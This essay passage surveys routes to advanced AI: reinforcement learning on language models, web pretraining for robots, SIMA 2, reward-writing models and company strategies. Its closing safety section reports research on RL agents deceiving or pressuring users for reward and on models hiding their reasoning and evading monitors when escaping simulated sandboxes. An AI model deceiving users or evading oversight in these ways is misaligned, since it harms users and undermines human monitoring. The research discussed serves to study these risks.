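Even so, Vedder writes that most of the computation for training language models now goes into reinforcement learning. Ord also worries that the gains depend on long reasoning, which users must pay for every time. Epoch AI agrees but expects the price of any given ability to keep falling, very roughly by a factor of five to ten each year. For example, scoring about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark took 43 million output tokens in April 2025. In December it took about 5 million and cost roughly a third as much. Cheaper reasoning would help a robot plan a chore but not catch a falling mug, because there is no time for long reasoning while the mug falls.

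## What happens when the paths are combined?

Developers can usually combine several sources of experience. The language models that proved theorems in 2026 learnt first from text and then by trial and error. Figure's Helix 02 joined a pretrained vision-language model to a balance network trained in simulation. The success of such systems cannot be attributed to a single path, but researchers can find out what each ingredient contributes by leaving out one at a time.

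### Reinforcement learning on a language model

Combining reinforcement learning with a language model treats the model as an agent. The text so far is the observation, each new token is an action, and the reward comes after a program checks the finished answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists comparison with a known answer, a compiler, software tests and a proof checker as possible ways to check it.

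The Chinese company DeepSeek described the method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first model of this kind, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained language model and saw no human examples of reasoning at this stage. For each question it wrote 16 attempts. A simple program gave a reward for the right final answer and another for the right layout. The training program then compared the attempts with one another:

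A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Here r is an attempt's reward and A is its advantage. Leaving the layout reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens of right attempts more likely and those of wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. The group average replaces a critic network, so DeepSeek did not have to train one. The method also limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

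If an attempt includes a pointless detour but still reaches the right answer, training makes the detour more likely too. But R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, and over that many, useful steps should appear more often in attempts that succeed than in those that fail.

When all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this especially severe in unfamiliar domains. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success. DeepSeek's training went through its questions 1.6 times, so R1-Zero would have learned nothing from nearly all problems of that difficulty.

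During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, although DeepSeek had rewarded neither. Its answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and more rounds of training. Open-ended requests have no correct answer to check against, so for these DeepSeek trained a second network to predict which answers people prefer and used its predictions as rewards. It used those rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model could learn to exploit the second network's mistakes.

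### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do anything it could not do before. They compared models before and after the training, and counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about nine percentage points higher before the training than after it.

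Two invented problems show how this can happen. Before training, a model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. Afterwards it solves the first in 90% and the second never:

| | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful, but it can no longer solve a problem that the original could. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that this loss occurs mostly on problems the original model rarely solves, because its correct answers seldom appear in the small groups of attempts used for training.

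Yue and colleagues concluded that the training brings out reasoning the original model already contains. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of those problems. Their direct evidence that the original model would have produced the trained model's reasoning is weaker, because it comes from 16 answers to each of two problems. They also found that a model can learn new patterns by copying the written reasoning of a stronger model.

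Later experiments with small models have narrowed the dispute. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all of their models' training data. They pretrained models on artificial word problems of two to ten arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of various lengths. For problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised only the score for a single attempt. But training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, also raised the share of longer problems solved within 128 attempts, which counts as new ability by Yue's own measure.

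Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, saw a similar widening. They interrupted the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model after 4 billion of its 50 billion tokens and immediately applied reinforcement learning. Its score on school mathematics rose from about 2% to 18%, and it also solved more problems within 32 attempts. The range of problems it could solve narrowed only if it first learnt to copy worked solutions, so Bansal and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the copying. This can't be the whole explanation, because the range also narrowed for Yue's mathematics models, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The studies also differ in that Yue's team gave many of its models far more than 32 attempts. A likelier reason for the widening is that a barely trained model has more left to learn, which fits Zhang's results.

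In the newest of these experiments, Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested how much a model must know beforehand. The task was to apply two operations to a string of digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 23451 and then 53451. These are the results for one of three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, on sequences of two to four operations:

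| What the model had learnt first | One attempt, before → after | 64 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 examples of combining them | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Both, plus 300 examples | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

This model knew both operations perfectly, but that didn't help it until it sometimes combined them by itself. Very few successes can be enough for reinforcement learning to work. Another model, Gemma, solved none of the test problems before reinforcement learning and only six of 2,000 training problems, with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 48%.

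So reinforcement learning does extend what a model can do, but only if the model already succeeds occasionally. The process can be repeated, because a model that has learned to solve easier problems reliably will occasionally solve problems that were previously out of reach. This matters most for long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and the pretrained model gets each right 90% of the time. It would complete the proof less than once in 10⁴⁵ attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99.9%, it would succeed 37% of the time. Nobody could have obtained the proof by sampling from the pretrained model, even if one could say it was "already present" there.

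Pretraining is close to indispensable here. A language model with random settings and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer on average once in 10⁵⁰ tries, so in practice the checker would never have a correct answer to reward. AlphaZero could start from random play because random games of chess sometimes end in a win.

Such a model's knowledge of objects and physics also comes from pretraining. Checking its answers against an answer key can make the model calculate more reliably whether a mug will tip, but it supplies no new facts about mugs. Zhang and colleagues found that their models could not carry a skill over to a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, when examples of that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, but could when they made up 1%. For Bansal's model, more mathematical text in pretraining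 increased the benefit of reinforcement learning more than quadrupling the network's size did. A checker connected to a simulator or a laboratory could add physical knowledge, but most checkers in use test mathematics and software.

### What web pretraining gives a robot

Robots have the opposite problem, because they have plenty of contact with objects but few examples to learn from. Two Google models from 2023 used knowledge from the web to make up for this. One of them, PaLM-E, fed camera images into a language model, which wrote out the steps of a task for a separate policy to carry out. In one demonstration, a robot pushed green blocks towards a toy turtle, although the model's robot training data contained no turtle.

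RT-2 produced the movements itself. Google divided each component of a movement, such as how far the gripper travels sideways, into 256 steps and wrote the step number as a token. A single network could then learn from both robot recordings and questions about web pictures. In situations that the robot data did not cover, RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials, compared with 32% for its predecessor RT-1. It could carry a drink can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, although the robot recordings contained no mention of her.

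RT-2 was also a much larger network than RT-1, so the gain might have come from size. Google checked this by training a version of RT-2 from random weights on robot data alone, and it did very badly. Web pretraining was therefore necessary for a network of that size with that amount of robot data. RT-2 applied the movements in its robot data to new objects and words, but web pretraining did not teach it new movements.

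Physical Intelligence's experiment with π0.5 supports the same conclusion. Web images and text helped the robot only with unfamiliar instructions, apparently by helping it work out which object a person meant.

Helix 2.5 handled towels in an unfamiliar bedroom without starting from a language model, so pretraining on language is not necessary for that task. But it used a separate policy for each chore, so the robot hardly had to interpret instructions, which is the skill that web data improved in π0.5. A robot asked to fetch "the thing you'd use to get a wine stain out" would need knowledge that may never appear in videos of people tidying up.

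Many robot models still begin with language because text was more plentiful than any other kind of data, according to Pezzulo and colleagues. That reason is getting weaker as companies record more video of people at work. A robot trained on both uses web data mostly to learn what things are called and what they are for, and recordings of robots and people to learn how things behave when touched.

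### A language model that plays video games

*SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that uses a language model to act in simulated worlds. SIMA 2 sees a game on the screen as a person would and writes out keyboard and mouse commands. It is a small version of Google's Gemini model that DeepMind trained further in three stages. First it learnt from recordings of people playing while following instructions. DeepMind then added examples in which a larger Gemini model had written suitable reasoning and dialogue. Finally, it practised by reinforcement learning on tasks whose completion a program could check, for instance by reading a message on the screen.

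SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in the games it had trained on, compared with 31% for its predecessor, SIMA 1, and 71% for people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). The people knew the games but had the same time limits as the agent, some as short as three seconds, and they did better without those limits. SIMA 1's score comes from a new and much harder set of tasks, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025).

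The SIMA Team also tested Gemini without any game training. The small model completed 3.2% of tasks and a larger one 7.0%, despite considerable work on the instructions. Experience of acting was evidently necessary, since being able to identify a campfire is not enough to work out which keys to press to reach it.

The language model's contribution is harder to measure. SIMA 2 could understand a request to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", which SIMA 1 could not have done because it had learnt language only from game recordings. SIMA 2 also follows instructions in French, German and Chinese, although all its game training was in English. But its training methods also differed from SIMA 1's, and the team did not report results for a version with the new training but without Gemini.

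The two games kept out of training are more informative. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 could only dig up dirt and fight spiders, while SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories. Gemini probably already knew a lot about Minecraft, because so much has been written about it online. Such knowledge explains less of the improvement in ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024, where SIMA 2 also beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points. First-time players completed only about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The team warns against comparing these scores too directly with the agent's, because people more often ran out of time and the agent more often searched in the wrong places.

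SIMA 2 could then keep learning in ASKA without human demonstrations. One Gemini model suggested tasks, and another scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. On a fixed set of tasks, SIMA 2 passed fewer than a quarter at first and all of them by the end, when its average score was higher than that of experienced players. But the same kind of model gave both the training rewards and the final scores, so part of the gain could reflect that model's scoring biases. A second test, in which people gave the agent instructions, avoids this problem. After practising on tasks that Gemini had set, the agent got much further through the game than before and built a shelter within an hour.

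The team repeated the exercise in worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores then improved on most tasks in natural landscapes where it had not practised. Neural networks supplied the world, the tasks, the scores and the agent. This comes close to the self-generating curriculum that Clune, a member of the team, proposed in 2019, and it puts part of Silver and Sutton's programme into practice. It also removes the usual safeguards against error. If Genie 3 let an agent walk through a fence, Gemini might reward the shortcut, and nothing in the system would correct either error. The tasks mainly involved navigation, so they hardly tested physics.

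In the mug example, SIMA 2's knowledge of what objects are for comes largely from Gemini, and its knowledge of what actions do comes from the games. Those games greatly simplify handling objects, because a player can often pick something up by pressing a key, without choosing a grip or a force. Frederic Besse of DeepMind told reporters that a robot needs both a high-level understanding of what to do and control of its joints and wheels. SIMA 2 provides evidence about the high-level understanding. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called playing in real time from the screen alone "hard mode" but said the real world is "both harder and easier than video games", according to NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

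Learning to act did not make SIMA 2 better at reasoning. After training, it scored 8% lower than the original Gemini model on a programming test, 15% lower on competition mathematics and 20% lower on graduate-level science, relative to the original scores. The team calls these losses minor, but the drop in science is large. Pezzulo and colleagues give a reason to hope that learning to act could improve reasoning. In rats, brain cells that mark places in a maze can also mark pitches when the animal has to find a particular sound, so circuits for moving about may support more abstract thought. SIMA 2 showed no such benefit, but adding games to a finished language model is very different from learning to move first.

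Its memory is also short because it has to react quickly. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes DeepMind's partnership with the makers of EVE Online, a space game whose thousands of players share one continuously changing world. The research will begin in an offline copy of the game, and its aims include memory, continual learning and plans that last for months.

### Language models that write rewards and worlds

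A language model can also help to train a robot without controlling it. In Eureka (2023), a system from Nvidia and several universities, GPT-4 read a simulator's code and a description of a task, then wrote a program to calculate the reward. After a policy had practised with that reward, GPT-4 received a summary of the results and improved the program. Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. One policy learnt to spin a pen in a simulated five-fingered hand.

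Such a program for carrying a mug might give one point for every centimetre the mug moves towards the middle of the table and subtract two for every degree of tilt beyond ten. A robot that moves the mug 30 centimetres but tips it to 25 degrees scores 0, while one that moves it only 20 centimetres but keeps it nearly level scores 20. The simulator may contain no liquid, yet the policy learns to carry the mug as if it were full, because the language model has learned from human writing that tilted mugs spill. The language model makes up for physics that the simulator lacks, much as engineers did in *Hiking in the Wild* by penalising steps near an edge.

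The simulator still supplies the exact physics, such as how a pen moves between two fingers. GPT-4 only had to write a reward for turning the pen without dropping it. People can write such rewards themselves, so the language model is useful rather than necessary for any one task, but nobody could write them by hand for every task a general robot might face.

Eureka's successor, DrEureka (2024), also had the language model choose how far to vary settings such as friction during training. A four-legged robot trained this way balanced on a real yoga ball, even though the simulator had treated the ball as rigid. In OMNI-EPIC (2025), which Clune helped to develop, the language model writes the code for whole new environments, along with a test of whether the agent has succeeded. It also tries to choose tasks that are neither too easy nor too similar to earlier ones. This addresses the main weakness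 of XLand, where a programmer had to add every new kind of object. But the objects in these worlds still move according to an ordinary physics engine, and if the language model gives a mug the wrong weight, the agent will learn to lift a mug that is heavier or lighter than a real one.

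## Which path should come first, and who has bet on which?

People can put one path first without expecting the others to fail. A company has only so many researchers and computer chips, so it has to choose what to work on first, and progress on one path can make another easier. OpenAI is the clearest example, because it has changed its mind about robots more than once.

### OpenAI and its robots

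OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020, a year after it presented the hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba revealed the decision on a podcast in 2021. According to AIM's *Why Did OpenAI Disband Its Robotics Team?*, Zaremba had expected robots to go far with reinforcement learning and data they generated themselves, but had come to believe that pretraining gave a model "100x cheaper IQ points". Developers had no comparable data for robots. VentureBeat reports him saying that the work would probably have continued "if we were a robotics company". So he still believed in the approach, but thought other work would lead to AGI sooner.

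Zaremba also said that robots could be made to succeed by collecting a lot of data or by developing video models as powerful as the text models. OpenAI later tried both. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) dates the company's return to robotics to 2024, when it announced a partnership with Figure, while The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* dates it to January 2025. In February 2025 the company began setting up a San Francisco laboratory to collect robot data, where about 100 people worked in three shifts, according to 凤凰网's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), a Chinese report on the robotics team. The team grew out of a research programme on simulating the world, which also absorbed the makers of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. 虎嗅's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026), on the company's return to building robots, counted 27 robotics vacancies in September 2026,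 up from 11 in May. They included jobs in motors, sensors and supply chains.

Then, in November 2026, OpenAI dissolved the separate team, moving the researchers into its main research group and the hardware staff into its applied division. The company told Shao that at the start of the year its researchers had expected to build on models like Sora. They changed their minds when GPT-6 Astra, a general model released in September, could control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the move as a sign that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem".

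OpenAI denies that disbanding its robotics team is a retreat. It still plans to show a humanoid robot in 2027. According to *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026), an article on the reorganisation, 15 robotics jobs remained open, out of more than 800 across the company. But OpenAI also had financial reasons to simplify, so the decision doesn't only reflect its judgement about what works. It reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

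In 2020 OpenAI thought robots were a slow way to reach AGI. By 2026 it also thought a more general model was the quickest way to get good robots.

### Language models first, because they can do research

A language model that can do AI research could speed up work on every other path. The mathematician I. J. Good made the underlying argument in 1964, in a passage quoted in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The machine would not need a body to start this process, because much of AI research consists of writing and running programs.

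Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest that this has begun. Its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

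Claude's share of the work differs from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. If its share were 90%, research would go ten times as fast, because only the remaining tenth would take any time.

Whether this justifies starting with language models depends on how far automation goes. Suppose that good household robots need ten years of research at today's pace, and that a company could spend three years on language models first:

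| Speed of research after three years | Years until good robots |
|---|---|
| No faster | 13 |
| 1.35 times as fast | 10.4 |
| 10 times as fast | 4 |

Going straight to robots would take ten years, so the detour saves time only if it makes later research more than 1.43 times as fast.

Critics can reply that thinking is not the main bottleneck. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and faster programming does not produce more chips. Robotics is also limited by the time physical trials take, since a robot needs two minutes to attempt a two-minute chore no matter how clever its designer is.

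Language models can get round part of that limit by improving simulators. 虎嗅's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), on whether OpenAI will dominate robotics, describes a demonstration in which a researcher gave Astra camera views and movement data from a real robot. Astra calibrated the cameras, reconstructed the scene, estimated its physical properties and rebuilt it in the MuJoCo simulator. Building varied and accurate worlds by hand has been one of the most laborious parts of the simulation path, so this help could matter more than faster coding. However, this is a single demonstration, and the reconstruction's error was not measured.

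### World models first

Yann LeCun left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris, which reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) summarises his view that language models are useful and handle symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence. On this view, they lack a world model, which LeCun says in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) gives an agent a way "to predict the consequences of its own actions". Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs in San Francisco, similarly argues that language models learn the structure of text, whereas world models learn the structure of space and time, including how light falls on a surface and how objects respond to force.

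If they are right, the order matters a great deal, because planning would depend on physical prediction and a company that perfected a language model first would have to add that ability afterwards. Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, gives the example of picking up a coffee mug, which involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup. He considers this much more complex than predicting the next word.

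OpenAI's experience in 2026 counts against this order. The company had a leading video generator and expected it to be the basis for robots, but then found that its general model, Astra, could already control them. This does not refute LeCun, who rejects generators like Sora because they predict pixels. Astra may also have a world model that nobody designed, since it takes images as well as text and may have learned to model physical consequences during training. The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives some reason to expect this of any agent that can pursue a wide range of long-term goals. So Astra is evidence that developers need not build a separate world model first, but it does not show that a general agent can do without one.

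The term "world model" also covers very different projects. Li calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today", and LeCun says it is becoming a buzzword. Overworld, a small company in Rhode Island, uses the idea to make video-game scenes that change as a character moves through them. An investor in world models may therefore be funding a robot's planner or a better game.

### Learning from experience first

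Richard Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that never stop learning. *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore always approximate, and the agent has to keep updating it. For example, no amount of earlier training could teach a person which stair creaks in their new house. Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence and considers training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

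This hypothesis is as much a problem for the simulation path of 2020 as for language models, because it implies that no simulator will be rich enough. Systems could still learn from reward, but they would have to do so in the real world.

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has much more money. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest first round of venture funding, which valued it at $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning and has hired several of Silver's former colleagues from DeepMind's AlphaStar project. It will train its systems on the newest chips that Google rents out, according to Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*.

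The case for doing this before scaling language models further is that learning from human data may limit a system as well as speed its progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of possible routes from general intelligence to superintelligence, lists an "abstraction barrier" among the likely obstacles. A system that has learnt from human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw data. If so, more pretraining would make it better at human ways of thinking but never take it beyond them.

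Mathematics is the natural place to look for such a barrier, and pretrained models have not hit one there so far. Working with Claude, Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude could not have copied from any text, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in November 2026. But a proof can combine existing concepts in a new way, so the result does not settle whether these models could invent a concept as new as gravity once was. A practical objection to starting from nothing is that an agent may never stumble on its first reward. Even AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human matches, and only then improved by playing against copies of itself.

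Continual learning is a more convincing reason for Oak Lab's work, because today's language models do it only by a workaround. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test with simulated robots in which each model practised a task five times, then started again with no memory of the practice except the notes and programs it had written. Notes may be enough for learning where the plates go, but they seem less suited to learning how hard to grip one, which is difficult to put into words.

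### Robots first

Those who would start with robots argue that some knowledge comes only from physical contact. Brooks has made this case about touch. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises a similar argument from Russ Tedrake of MIT, that robot companies on factory floors collect data specific to each site, which general datasets cannot reproduce. A language model might correctly describe how conveyor belts work in general but miss that one particular belt sticks on cold mornings. A company that waits to work on robots until its general model is ready would also delay collecting this data.

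Astra made the argument look weaker within weeks of its release. Language models had produced robot movements before, but *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) says the earlier studies "establish feasibility, not a general replacement for pretrained control". In an Nvidia study of simulated handling tasks, an agent running Astra succeeded in 74.8% of attempts, compared with 51.0% for specialised robot policies. Part of that lead came from the software around the model. When Astra generated the movements directly, it succeeded in 66.3% of attempts, according to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), which covers the end of OpenAI's robotics team.

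*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested Astra in simulation and on real robots, and found that the surrounding software also matters. The model did worse when it had to specify every joint angle than when it specified where the gripper should go and a conventional program controlled the joints. It therefore seems better at choosing a position for the gripper than at working out how to move the arm there.

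Astra's failures are concentrated where the robots-first argument would predict. 虎嗅 reports that, with a robot arm, Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. The bowl tolerates an error of several centimetres, while the slot requires the arm to feel, or at least infer, which way the piece is catching. In the simulated humanoid test, the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five dishes were put in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

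Speed is an even larger problem. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot had the model control 30 seconds of simulated walking. This took 250 calls to the model, averaging almost 40 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. Galbot paused the simulator during each call, but a physical robot would still be subject to gravity while it waited in mid-step.

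Roboticists disagree about whether this is temporary. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks that one large model could eventually both reason and move well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton replies that Astra is too slow, reacts poorly to sudden changes and is too big to run on a robot, so the robot would still need its own small model in case the connection failed. *VICTR* (2026) takes a middle position after a small trial, finding that Astra is already a capable planner but that policies trained for robots are still better at physical execution.

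This suggests that a system can learn to decide what to do with a mug without robotics coming first. Robot data still looks necessary for handling contact and reacting quickly, so companies that wait for better language models may find those problems just as hard as before.

### Investors and researchers

Companies have put money behind all four priorities:

| Priority | Company | Reported commitment |
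|---|---|---|
| World models | AMI Labs | $1 billion first round |
| Experience | Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion first round |
| Robots | NEURA | Up to $1.4 billion in funding |
| Robots | Figure | Plans for up to 100,000 graphics processors |
| Language models | OpenAI | $10.9 billion operating loss in one quarter |

The companies pursuing alternatives to language models are well funded for new companies, but have much less money than the companies they hope to overtake. OpenAI lost about three times as much in a quarter as the first three companies in the table raised in these rounds together, although the loss in the last row reflects the cost of serving customers as well as research.

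Researchers have been more doubtful about the leading path than investors. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field. Of these, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies (van der Weij), and 53% were in North America (The Decoder). In the survey, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. At about the same time, Dario Amodei was saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026" (Fortune, 2025).

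The question covered current approaches of every kind, though people often cite this result as a vote against language models. Respondents who think AGI needs world models, robots or a method nobody has invented would all have given the same answer. The question also left out research automation. A respondent could doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI and still expect a scaled-up language model to discover whatever is missing.

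The answers also predate the mathematical results of 2026 and Astra's work with robots, so opinions may have changed. But the dispute continues, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, describes the question of whether scaling will be enough as "arguably the central disagreement" among forecasters.

### A list of routes from 2021

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked what researchers could have built in 2020 with a trillion times more computing power. ("OOM" stands for order of magnitude, a factor of ten.) He described five projects:

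- a giant successor to AlphaStar, trained on a great many games and on text;
- a giant language model whose copies divide up a problem and work on the parts;
- a simulated world in which intelligence evolves;
- an engineering program that tests huge numbers of designs in detailed simulations;
- a rough model of a human brain, with a search program to fill in the unknown settings.

The language model most resembles what has since been built, since companies now run teams of AI agents that divide up work in much this way. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 somewhat resembles the game-player, although it began as a language model and learnt games later. Simulated evolution and brain models have produced nothing comparable. None of the five projects involved training physical robots, which makes sense because the thought experiment was about computing power, and extra chips do not make a robot's hand move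 faster.

Language models also needed far less than the trillion-fold increase to get as far as they have. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier. That is at most about 300 times as many as GPT-3, or two and a half of Kokotajlo's twelve factors of ten. Better methods and data made up much of the difference. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which jefftk reports is forecasting an intelligence explosion starting in 2027.

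### Safety as a reason to choose

Some researchers would choose the path that is easiest to control over the one that is fastest or most likely to work. Language models seem to have two advantages here. They often write out their reasoning before they act, so a person or a program can check it for signs of deception. They also learn concepts such as honesty and harm from human writing. An agent that has learnt only from reward might have neither these concepts nor readable reasoning. The hide-and-seek agents, for example, rode on boxes to get their reward, and nothing in their training represented what their designers would have thought of it.

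Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, applied this concern to Silver and Sutton in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Byrnes agrees with them that the most powerful future systems will probably be reinforcement-learning agents, but disagrees that user feedback would keep such agents safe. An agent rewarded when users report satisfaction can earn that reward by helping them, but also by deceiving or pressuring them, and a more capable agent has more ways to do so. On this account, the problem is worse than users missing a bad result, because the agent gains by influencing what they notice and report.

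The advantage of readable reasoning is shrinking. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute therefore still believes that other methods cannot fully replace visible reasoning.

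Language models are also becoming more like the agents that worry Byrnes, since developers now use reinforcement learning for so much of their training. Pretraining still gives them human concepts, but a model can have the concept of honesty without behaving honestly. A system's safety may thus depend less on which path it came from than on how much of its behaviour was shaped by rewards that people can't check.

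Research automation makes the choice harder, because critics of it are alarmed by the same speed that makes language models attractive. Good's argument required the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". jefftk thinks disastrous mistakes are likely at the current pace. For anyone who agrees, the ability of language models to accelerate every other path is a reason to hold them back.
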